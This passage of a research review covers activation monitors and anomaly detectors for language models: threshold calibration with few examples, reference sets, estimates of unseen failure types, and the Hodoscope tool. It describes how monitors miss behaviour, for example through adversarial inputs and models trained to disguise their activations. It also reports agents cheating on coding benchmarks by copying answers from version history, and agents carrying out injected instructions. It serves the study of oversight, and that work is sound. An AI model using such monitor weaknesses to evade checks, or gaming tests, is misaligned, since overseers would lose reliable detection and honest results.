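A model may also do something harmful while its activations stay within the normal range. Henzinger and colleagues point out that an activation inside a box need not belong to the same class as the examples used to build the box. Boxes can therefore miss a new class, for the same reason that a pattern monitor can miss a scooter that resembles a car.

Bob calls a review positive if it mentions any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Both models learned this rule, but the online detectors averaged close to chance on this task. Johnston and colleagues did not establish why, but the rule may be close enough to how a model normally judges sentiment that the activations hardly change.

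Detectors sometimes fail because they use the wrong signal, even though the evidence is present. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of only 0.51 on activations but 0.96 on attribution. Bob's rule for this task depends on words such as "not" and "never", so applying it may involve different attention heads than usual, even if the resulting activations look ordinary. When Mistral judged reviews, the offline quantum entropy score reached an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.66 for the local outlier factor on activations.

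Combining several signals hasn't worked well so far. EleutherAI tried joining activations and attribution before scoring them, and also tried averaging their separate scores, but neither method significantly improved detection overall. On some tasks, good results also depended on settings that may be hard to tune. A developer with no example of an anomaly can't tell which signal or setting will work.

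Deliberate evasion makes the problem worse. EleutherAI tested the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. The detector's AUROC was about 0.8 with a standard classifier, but no better than chance with one designed to resist such images.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue that all detectors that look for unusual activations are vulnerable to inputs designed to produce normal ones. Their alternative makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether its behaviour on a new input changes in step with its behaviour on trusted examples. They report AUROCs above 0.98 for several kinds of hidden trigger in language models, including models trained to disguise their activations. However, the method has to run many altered copies of the model, so it loses much of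 the computational savings that make activation monitors attractive.

### Learning only from safe text

The largest claims for learning only from normal data come from T3, a system that doesn't read the monitored model's activations. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes how T3 passes each prompt to three embedding models, which are separate networks that turn texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. T3 can also check a model's answer as the model writes it, but it uses only the text, so it could not detect, for instance, that a model is lying in an ordinary-looking answer. Its results are therefore evidence about learning from normal data in general more than about activation monitors.

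The researchers fitted T3 to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. For each new prompt, T3 uses three embedding models and computes four statistics from each, describing where the prompt lies relative to its safe neighbours. A second program, fitted to the same statistics for safe prompts, then scores how unusual the twelve numbers are. In a separate comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.944, while ordinary distance had 0.733. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the toxic texts stood out more clearly when the distance accounted for how safe texts vary.

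Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 produces up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models that other developers trained on harmful examples. The clearest case is OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of these posts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the specialised model DuoGuard flagged 75.2%, about 37 times as many. Another specialised model, PolyGuard, flagged 53%, about 26 times as many as T3. On a collection of online comments, the commercial service Perspective API flagged 14.1% of safe prompts and T3 flagged 17.2%.

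The comparison also favours T3 because the safe test prompts came from the same collections as its training data. Those collections consist of instructions to chatbots, while many of the harmful texts were social media posts, so a detector could do well by recognising that a post isn't an instruction. Two of T3's four statistics also depend on the other texts in the same test, so a large batch of similar offensive posts could make each one easier to flag than it would be alone among ordinary prompts.

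Harmful requests to a chatbot are a better test, and the results on them varied. The table gives the better result from T3's two versions for each measure.

| Test set | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged when catching 95% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 16% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 78% |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 81% |

AdvBench shows that T3 can detect more than the difference between posts and instructions. However, DuoGuard had a higher AUROC than T3 on BeaverTails (about 0.85) and XSTest (about 0.84). On OR-Bench, which tests whether a system wrongly flags harmless prompts that look harmful, T3 had a false positive rate of 22%, compared with 44% for DuoGuard and 15% for Llama Guard, another specialised model.

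T3 did about as well as chance when the "safe" data it was fitted to contained toxic text. Ganguly and colleagues fitted it to the preferred answers in a dataset of paired chatbot replies and tested whether it would flag the rejected ones. The preferred answers also contained a lot of toxic text, and some pairs differed by only a word or two. Every other method they tried also scored near chance. With a properly curated reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful demands reworded as innocent study questions.

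An activation monitor has the same weakness if its developer takes the reference set from ordinary traffic, because that traffic may already contain a behaviour nobody has noticed. One bad case in a million barely changes a mean or a covariance, but it can widen a box fitted around the reference set, or give the next bad case a close neighbour in that set.

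## How are reference sets and alarm thresholds calibrated when examples are few?

After building a detector, a developer has to decide which scores raise an alarm. With a pattern monitor or an anomaly detector, the developer also has to choose which examples to store for comparison. Both decisions require examples. Even a detector with a high AUROC may have no usable threshold.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, divides the problem of setting a threshold into three questions:

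- Are there enough harmless examples to guarantee that false alarms stay below a chosen rate?
- Does a threshold that meets this guarantee catch enough of the bad behaviour?
- Do the inputs in use resemble the examples used to set the threshold?

Collecting more harmless examples makes the guarantee possible, but it doesn't help the detector separate good behaviour from bad or ensure that future traffic will resemble past traffic.

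### How many negative examples does a threshold need?

Suppose a developer scores $m$ harmless examples, sets the threshold at the highest score among them, and raises an alarm for anything above it. None of the $m$ examples raises an alarm, but harmless inputs missing from the sample may score higher and cause false alarms.

Let $t^*$ be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless inputs exceed. The false positive rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below $t^*$, and that happens only if all $m$ examples scored below $t^*$. Each example does so with probability 0.95. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, the developer therefore needs

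$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

which means at least 59 examples. The same calculation with 0.99 in place of 0.95 gives 299 for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Independent negative examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0009% | about 330,000 |

At the last rate, half of all alarms would be real in the earlier example of a behaviour that occurs ten times in a million interactions. Ordinary traffic can supply 330,000 examples, but at that frequency about three of them would be real cases. If one of those cases has the highest score, it sets the threshold, and the monitor will miss every future case that scores no higher. Someone would have to check the highest-scoring examples by hand before setting the threshold.

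These are the minimum numbers for any guarantee, and a developer who has only the minimum must use a very strict threshold. With 100 negatives, letting 5% of them raise an alarm would put the threshold at the sixth-highest score, which five examples exceed. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the developer can set the threshold no lower than the second-highest score, which one example exceeds. With 372 negatives, the developer can lower the threshold to the twelfth-highest score, so that 3% of the sample raises an alarm.

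The examples also have to be independent. An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and the monitor scores each step, but scores from the same task tend to be similar. Gao therefore counts tasks instead of steps, and uses the highest score in each harmless task. The false alarm rate is then the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm, which is the relevant measure because one alarm is enough to interrupt a task. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks would have at least one.

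### High AUROC, few detections

Gao set thresholds this way for probes on four tasks, then tested them on new data. One probe detects high-stakes messages, using McKenzie and colleagues' data. Another predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. The other two probes monitor agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. One, in AgentDojo, predicts whether an agent that has just read an injected instruction will carry it out. The other, in ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents on business software in a browser, predicts whether the agent will fail its task.

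The table gives results for thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate below 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence.

| Task | Negatives used for the threshold | AUROC | Recall (and false positive rate), 5% threshold | Recall (and false positive rate), 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
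| Injections carried out | 100 | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| Failed browser tasks | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The browser agent had only 23 independent negatives, and setting a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm rate takes 29. Gao's rule in that case is to raise no alarms, but Gao warns against counting the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

The high-stakes probe had 69 negative examples, just enough to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit. The only threshold allowed was the highest score among those examples, which was stricter than necessary. Only 1.0% of harmless test messages exceeded it, and the probe missed half of the high-stakes ones. More negatives would probably have allowed a lower threshold.

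More negatives would have helped less with refusals. A looser threshold for the 5% rate, set without the 95% guarantee, caught only 75% of refusals, compared with 72% with the guarantee. Most of the missed refusals therefore had scores no higher than those of many harmless requests. Separating the two would require a better detector rather than a better threshold.

At the 10% threshold, the injection probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 negative test cases (18.7%), although its 100 calibration cases supported a false positive rate of at most 8.9%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been less than 0.2%. The test cases came from the same benchmark but involved different user tasks, and this difference was apparently enough to invalidate the guarantee.

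On AgentDojo, Gao also tested a probe that averages activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.92, higher than that of the probe in the table, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold and only four at the 10% threshold. These results are not fully comparable, because each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to exceed the highest score among all the harmless attempts in a case, which is stricter.

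The number of attempts per case matters a great deal. Gao reanalysed ten versions of the data, each with one attempt per case, and only four had enough negatives to set a 5% threshold. At a 10% threshold, the recall of a monitor that combined activations with the text ranged from 0 to 96% across the ten, so a developer with a small test set could measure a recall anywhere in that range.

None of the monitors reached 80% recall at both thresholds, the target Gao chose for the study. The probes were still useful on two tasks. At the 5% threshold, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% on high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% on refusals.

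Choosing the detector with the highest AUROC can also be a mistake. Gao trained another refusal detector specifically for false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This kind of training isn't reliable, though, because recall dropped from 72% to 57% in a version aimed at rates below 5%.

### What a few positive examples show about recall

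A developer can guarantee a false positive rate without a single positive example, but not a recall. Suppose a monitor catches all of $n$ known cases that played no part in building it. If its true recall is $p$, the probability of this happening is $p^n$. The lowest recall that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

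With five cases, $p$ is about 0.55, so a monitor that caught all five may still miss nearly half of all cases.

| Known cases, all caught | Lower bound on recall (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The numbers 29 and 59 appear again because the calculation is the same as for false alarms. One miss lowers the lower bound on recall considerably, to 34% for a monitor that catches four out of five cases. With no known cases, $n$ is 0 and $p^0$ is 1 for any recall $p$, so the data are equally consistent with a monitor that catches everything and one that catches nothing.

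Even a few dozen cases leave a lot of uncertainty about a monitor's detection rate. Gao's injection probe caught 20 of 38 cases at the 10% threshold, which gives a 95% interval of 36% to 69% for that rate.

A developer might prefer to set the threshold from the positive examples, just low enough to catch all five. If the next case comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the six scores, so it has a one in six chance of scoring lowest and being missed. The expected recall is therefore 5/6, or about 83%, and the lower bound is again 55%. Neither figure holds if the five cases were also used to train the detector. Setting the threshold this way also leaves the false positive rate uncontrolled, and a fifth of ordinary traffic might exceed the threshold.

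### Reference sets and long prompts

In a nearest-neighbour monitor, the stored examples affect the scores as well as the threshold. One such monitor, kNNGuard, needs no training and stores only 50 positive and 50 negative examples.

1. For each input, the monitored model receives an instruction to classify the text, followed by the text itself. The monitor records the activation at the last token in nine layers.
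2. At each layer, it subtracts the reference set's average from every entry and divides by the reference set's standard deviation.
3. It finds the 13 stored examples with the smallest cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. Each of them votes for its own label, and closer examples count for more.
4. It averages the results over the layers, giving more weight to layers that separate the stored positives from the stored negatives more clearly.

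If $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, the score at one layer is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

In a simplified example with three neighbours, two positives are at distances of 0.5 and 0.8 and a negative is at 0.4. Their weights are 2, 1.25 and 2.5, so the score is 3.25/5.75, or about 0.57.

The number of neighbours has to change when there are very few positives. If only three stored examples are positive, at least ten of the 13 neighbours are negative, so an input equally close to all 13 would score at most 3/13, or about 0.23.

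The full system adds a second score, based on embeddings from a small separate network that reads only the text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested both scores on two models with about four billion parameters each. The tasks were detecting harmful content and detecting answers that a supplied passage doesn't support. All the stored examples had at most 256 tokens.

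On inputs of similar length, the activation score had an average AUROC of 0.74 for harmful content and 0.99 for unsupported answers. On inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, both fell to about 0.55, little better than chance.

Ronchetti gives two reasons for the drop in the activation score. Activations at the last token shift as texts get longer, so long inputs end up far from every stored example, whatever their label. A single vector also retains too little information about one harmful sentence among several thousand tokens. The embedding score's network reads only the first 256 tokens, which cut off both the question and the answer in every long input with an unsupported answer.

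Length may not be the only thing that changed, however. The benchmark for unsupported answers combines six collections, and the short stored examples all came from one of them. On Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity between the average stored negative and the average new negative was 0.84 for short inputs, 0.18 for medium ones and 0.26 for long ones. Gemma-4-E4B-it showed the same pattern. The medium inputs were furthest from the stored examples, whereas the long ones should have been furthest if length alone moved the activations. Differences in subject or style between the collections probably explain part of the shift.

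Ronchetti then tried other reference sets. The mixed set has 25 short and 25 long examples with each label. The separate sets have 50 examples with each label for short inputs and 50 with each label for long ones, and the monitor uses the set that matches the input's length. In the last version, the monitor also scores the activation at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores. The table gives the AUROC of the activation score, averaged over the two models.

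| Reference set | Harmful content, 257–1,000 tokens | Harmful content, over 1,000 | Unsupported answers, 257–1,000 | Unsupported answers, over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mixed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Separate sets | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Separate sets, scored every 256 tokens | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The mixed set contains no more examples than the original one, so its gains come entirely from choosing different examples. But it slightly lowers AUROC on short prompts, where kNNGuard's combined score for harmful content fell from 0.81 to 0.79 on Qwen and from 0.75 to 0.70 on Gemma. The separate sets avoid this drop but require twice as many examples.

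Ronchetti recommends separate reference sets for short and long inputs by default, but on medium-length inputs they were worse at detecting unsupported answers than short examples alone. The monitor used the long set for any input above 256 tokens, although every example in that set had more than 512. Many medium-length inputs were therefore compared with much longer examples.

Scoring every 256 tokens worked well for harmful content, which tends to appear throughout a text. It didn't help with unsupported answers, because the answer comes at the end, so the earlier scores are computed before the model has processed it.

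On long harmful texts, the embeddings did better than the activations with every reference set. With the separate sets, the embedding score had an AUROC of 0.89 and the activation score had 0.72. On unsupported answers, the embeddings were close to chance at every length, so a developer can't simply replace activations with embeddings.

Ronchetti reports only AUROC and sets no thresholds. If scores depend on length, a developer who uses a separate reference set for each length will probably also need a separate threshold for each. Setting each threshold at a 5% false positive rate would require at least 59 negatives of that length in addition to the stored ones.

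### Which harmful examples, and how wide a margin?

kNNGuard compares an input with both positive and negative examples. LADE, which Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, stores only harmful requests and blocks any request that is close enough to them. It doesn't read activations. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer, so it isn't an activation monitor, but its developers had to make the same decisions about the reference set and the threshold.

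Lee and colleagues selected the 500 tokens whose average probabilities differed most between harmful and harmless requests. They represent each request as a list of 500 numbers and score it by its average distance to the five nearest requests in the reference set. The threshold is a quantile of the distances within that set. At the 0.90 quantile, for instance, about 90% of the harmful requests in the set have distances within the threshold.

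Lee and colleagues found that LADE's accuracy depended on which benchmark supplied its stored requests. Averaged over six models, LADE classified 96.6% of requests correctly with Hex-Phi, 94.9% with StrongReject and 93.0% with AdvBench. The error rate with AdvBench was about twice that with Hex-Phi, even though AdvBench is the largest of the three benchmarks. Lee and colleagues suggest that Hex-Phi did best because its requests form a tighter group. They also tuned the other settings for each benchmark, so a developer who changed only the stored requests might see a larger difference.

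Small changes to the quantile mattered about as much.

| Quantile | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 93.3% |
| 0.88 | 94.1% |
| 0.90 | 96.6% |
| 0.93 | 94.0% |
| 0.95 | 91.9% |
| 0.97 | 88.5% |
| 0.99 | 77.7% |

A higher quantile moves the threshold further out, so LADE blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. At the 0.99 quantile, the threshold depends on the few most unusual requests in a set of several hundred. With only five examples, even the 0.90 quantile depends on just the largest one or two distances.

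Lee and colleagues chose 0.90 based on these tests, which used thousands of labelled requests. Without such tests, a developer could easily have picked 0.95, which looks just as reasonable but more than doubles the errors.

Setting the threshold from harmful examples also let the false positive rate vary between models. With the same stored requests and quantile, LADE led to 82 refusals among 500 ordinary instructions on Mistral-7B and none on Gemma-7B. A few hundred harmless requests per model would have been enough to reveal and correct this difference.

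### How large and how tight should a reference set be?

Developers of image-classifier monitors faced the same trade-offs earlier. In *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023) applied methods from industrial quality control to a network that sorts images into ten classes. They stored activations from training images for each class. A new image's score is the share of stored examples that lie at least as far from their centre as the new image does, and the monitor raises an alarm if that share is 5% or less.

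The experiment tested reference sets of different sizes on ordinary test images and on 400 images of things the network had never learned, such as kangaroos and rockets. These results use Mahalanobis distance to measure how far out each image lies.

| Stored examples per class | Alarms on ordinary images | Alarms on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 43% | 88% |
| 4,000 | 34% | 79% |

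Larger reference sets reduced false alarms but also caught fewer of the unfamiliar images. Even with the largest set, the monitor raised alarms on 34% of ordinary images, although the threshold was meant to allow 5%. Some of those alarms were useful because the network had misclassified the images, but the rate was still 29% among images it classified correctly.

The way Malinovskaya and colleagues chose the stored images probably explains much of this. They took the images that the network classified with the highest confidence, so the smallest set contained only the most typical examples of each class. Ordinary test images are less typical, so they look unusual by comparison. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 examples, out of 5,000 available per class, added less typical images, which changed the set's composition as well as its size. A random sample of 2,000 might have given fewer false alarms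 than the 2,000 most typical images. This matters for a developer who can store only a few examples, because people tend to save the clearest cases.

Developers can also adjust how closely a monitor's boundary follows the stored examples. In Cheng and colleagues' early monitor, the radius γ did this. Wu and colleagues, whose monitor stores groups of boxes, proposed measuring it with what they call clustering coverage:

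1. Draw one box around all the stored activations of a class, and divide each side into as many equal parts as there are examples. With five examples and two neurons, this gives 25 cells.
2. Sort the examples into clusters and draw a smaller box around each cluster.
3. Calculate the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch.

In their example, one cluster contains the activations (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0), and its box touches 4 cells. The other contains (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2), and its box touches 3. Together, the two boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells touched by the single large box, a coverage of 28%. Most of the large box was therefore empty space in which the monitor would have accepted any activation.

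Using more clusters usually lowers coverage and makes the monitor stricter. With one cluster per example, each box shrinks to a point, so the monitor recognises only exact copies of the stored examples. Wu and colleagues suggest tracking how often new inputs fall into both a box built from correct decisions and one built from incorrect decisions. If smaller boxes remove this overlap, the original boxes were too large. If the overlap remains, the network itself doesn't separate correct from incorrect decisions.

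Developers can calculate coverage without any examples of the behaviour they want to detect, which is attractive when examples are scarce. But coverage measures only how tight the boxes are, and it is hard to interpret with many neurons. For example, with 40 neurons, a box half as wide as the large one in every dimension fills about a trillionth of the large box's volume.

### One threshold or several?

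A monitor usually covers several classes of behaviour and kinds of traffic, and a single threshold can perform very differently across them. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor with a 5% threshold raised false alarms in 2 of 75 negative cases, or 2.7%. Both were in the simulated Slack workspace, where the false-alarm rate was 14.3%. All the attacks it caught were also in Slack, so at this threshold it caught none in the other three applications.

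The 14.3% figure is based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Having so few cases of each kind is the main difficulty with setting separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% for each of four applications requires 59 independent negatives from each, or 236 in total, and Gao had 100. For 95% confidence that all four guarantees hold at once, the developer would need 86 from each. A developer with too few negatives can still use one threshold and report the results for each application separately, as Gao did.

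Separate thresholds for different classes of behaviour need fewer examples because the same harmless conversation can serve as a negative for phishing, deception and every other class. But false alarms add up across detectors, as they do in GAVEL rules that use OR. Twenty detectors that each flag 1% of harmless conversations will together flag about 18% if their errors are independent. Keeping the total below 1% requires a false alarm rate of only 0.05% per detector, which takes 5,990 negatives to calibrate.

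Alternatively, the developer can take the highest of the twenty scores for each conversation and set one threshold on that, which takes only 299 negatives for the same total. But this works only if scores are comparable across detectors. If the phishing detector often gives harmless emails a score of 0.6 and the deception detector gives lies 0.5, a single threshold high enough to avoid flagging those emails will miss every lie.

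To make the scores comparable, a developer can replace each one with its rank among harmless examples, much as Malinovskaya and colleagues did with distances. A deception score of 0.5 then counts as more suspicious than a phishing score of 0.6 if only one in a thousand harmless conversations exceeds the first and one in ten exceeds the second. This ranking requires a large sample of harmless examples. With 299 of them, a new harmless conversation has a 1 in 300 chance of outranking them all on any one detector, and up to a 1 in 15 chance of doing so on at least one of twenty. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 100 takes about 2,000 harmless examples.

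The developer can also divide the permitted false alarms unequally among classes, for instance by allowing more for sabotage than for spam. But nobody can measure how much a larger allowance raises recall for a class with no positive examples.

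## How are missed behaviours found and added to the monitor?

A better threshold doesn't help if the monitor can't detect a behaviour at any setting. The developer then has to estimate how much the monitor misses, search for possible cases, have people judge them, and train a detector on the real ones. Researchers have tested the training step and part of the search on activation monitors for language models. Wang and colleagues added physical jailbreaks to a probe's training data, and Johnston and colleagues used anomaly detectors to look for unfamiliar cases in quirky models. Evidence on the other steps comes from wearable sensors, coding agents, a text filter and image classifiers.

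### How much is uncovered?

If many types of failure appear only once in a sample of conversations, there are probably many others that happened not to appear. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into a method now called Good–Turing estimation. The chance that the next case belongs to a type not yet seen is about $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once among $n$ cases.

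Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and sort every failure they find into a type. If 140 types appear exactly once, an estimated 1.4% of all conversations (140/10,000) contain a type of failure that the reviewers have never seen. For a service with a million conversations a day, that would be about 14,000 conversations a day.

To see why this works, take one conversation out of the sample and check whether the others contain the same type of failure. They don't if its type appeared only once, and that is true of 140 conversations in 10,000. The removed conversation plays the part of the next one to arrive. More exactly, if type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected values of the estimate and of the true unseen share $M$ are

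$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad E[M] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

and these differ by at most $1/n$.

The unseen 1.4% probably consists of dozens of behaviour types, each occurring in less than about 0.03% of conversations. Any more common type had at least a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. One new detector would therefore cover little of the unseen share.

A single sample can also be misleading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability $1-\gamma$, the error is at most

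$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5.1 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 6.5%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 257,000 conversations. The guarantee holds for any distribution of types, so the usual error is probably much smaller.

The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising the failures they read, because a lie that nobody notices adds nothing to $f_1$. Held-out class tests and Checkervarty's transfer statistic $T$ can indicate before deployment how a monitor would perform on a missing kind, but not how common the missing kinds are.

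### When to stop looking

A developer who recalculates the estimate after every batch and stops testing once it looks low enough will tend to stop after a lucky batch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the developer wants to rule out a 1% or higher chance that the next conversation contains a new type of failure. The developer starts with a capital of 1 and, after each conversation, multiplies it by

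$$1 + \lambda(0.01 - x)$$

where $x$ is 1 if the conversation contained a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the chance really is 1% or more, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With $\lambda = 1$, it reaches 20 after 302 conversations in a row without a new failure. A test with its length fixed in advance needs 299, so the freedom to keep checking costs very little in this case.

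However, one new failure at that bet size would lose 99% of the capital. New failures are common early in testing, so Li and colleagues divide the capital among many starting times and bet sizes, which requires more conversations. On SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, their bounds were tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than an uncorrected one, which is valid for only a single check.

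Li and colleagues let the developer decide which failures count as new. One option is to call a failure new if the existing fixes wouldn't deal with it. For a monitor, the natural equivalent is a failure that the monitor would miss. But their method requires that adding failures to the record never makes an old failure new again, and retraining a monitor on more classes could make it miss failures it used to catch.

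### Types with too few examples

A type that reviewers have seen once or twice may still be too rare to train on. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore measure the share of future cases that belong to types with fewer than $\tau$ examples:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[N_n(x) < \tau]$$

Here $P(x)$ is the true probability of type $x$, $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears among $n$ cases, and the last factor is 1 if that number is below $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 1$ this is the unseen share again. For higher values, Good–Turing estimation gives

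$$B_n(\tau) \approx \frac{f_1 + 2f_2 + \dots + \tau f_\tau}{n}$$

where $f_2$ is the number of types seen twice, and so on. If the sample above also has 60 types seen twice and 35 seen three times, $B_n(3)$ is (140 + 120 + 105)/10,000, or 3.65%.

Pal and colleagues connect this measure to accuracy, and the same arithmetic works for recall. Suppose 30% of bad conversations belong to types with too few examples, and a monitor catches 20% of those and 95% of the others. Its overall recall is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 95%, or 72.5%. A better detector for the well-represented types could raise overall recall to 76% at most.

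Pal and colleagues' experiments didn't involve language models. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, 94.9% belonged to a type with fewer than five examples. The share was also 94.9% for wrist-sensor recordings divided into 1,674 short windows. They take this agreement as a sign that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

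The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. The wrist recordings cover only 12 activities, averaging about 140 windows each. Pal and colleagues subdivided these activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. They must have created at least 397 types for 94.9% of the windows to fall into types with four examples or fewer. On a public dataset, they increased the number of types from 14 to 44 and then to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time although the data stayed the same.

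The experiments also used each type's share of the sample in place of $P(x)$, and that share is zero for a type that never appeared. The 94.9% therefore measures how thinly the existing examples are spread, and unseen types contribute nothing to it.

A developer who applies either measure to a language model must assume that each failure belongs to one type and that reviewers sort failures consistently. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate types inflates the number of types seen only once. If 100 of the 140 single cases were rewordings of known failures, the estimate would fall from 1.4% to 0.4%. Types that are too broad make the estimate too low. If reviewers file every failure to follow instructions under one heading, the first unjustified refusal adds nothing to $f_1$, so the estimate does not reflect this new kind of failure.

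### Finding candidates for review

A developer who knows that 1.4% of conversations contain something new still has to find them. Asking a language model to look for misbehaviour works poorly if the model hasn't been told what to look for. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that was searching a project's version history for the answer to its task. Claude called this a routine step, and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

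Hodoscope is a tool for finding actions that are much more common in one group of agents than in others. The groups may be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests. It compares the agents' actions, not their activations.

1. A language model summarises each action in two lines, saying what the agent did and why, without details of the particular project.
2. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, and a second program places them on a flat map with similar actions close together.
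3. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. People inspect the areas where the difference is large, or read actions in an order that the tool suggests.

With $K$ groups, the difference for group $g$ at point $p$ is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the estimated density of group $g$. If one group has a density of 0.30 at some point and two others have 0.02 and 0.04, its difference there is 0.27. The suggested order also favours actions far from those already on the list, so that a reviewer doesn't read the same trick twenty times.

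Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code. Hodoscope led to the discovery that several models had copied the original code from the version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. The scores are all consistent with a test of 16 tasks. If that was the size, those four models solved two fewer tasks each, and some of that drop could be chance.

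Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten runs. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. In the SWE-bench test, one model had access to future fixes in the version history.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
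|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

None of these behaviours was very rare, as the random results show. On ImpossibleBench, cheating made up 1.1% of actions. A reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 100,000 actions to find a behaviour that occurs ten times in a million. Zhong and colleagues also warn that a behaviour confined to a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The tool loses much of its advantage when all the groups misbehave equally often. The published ranks count only actions from the group known to contain the misbehaviour, so a reviewer who doesn't know which of five models to suspect may have to read from five lists.

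A developer could try the same comparison on activations instead of summaries, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test this. When they compared raw actions without summaries, the actions tended to cluster by project instead of by purpose. Activations might have the same problem, because they also vary a great deal with the subject of a text.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to search activations. *Position* (2025) argues that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones, where simpler methods have often outperformed them. A reviewer could look for features that are active in one group of conversations and not in another. But *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that an autoencoder has no feature for a hidden behaviour unless the autoencoder's training data contained enough examples of it. The autoencoder might still represent a new behaviour as a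 combination of existing features, but this would be harder for a reviewer to spot.

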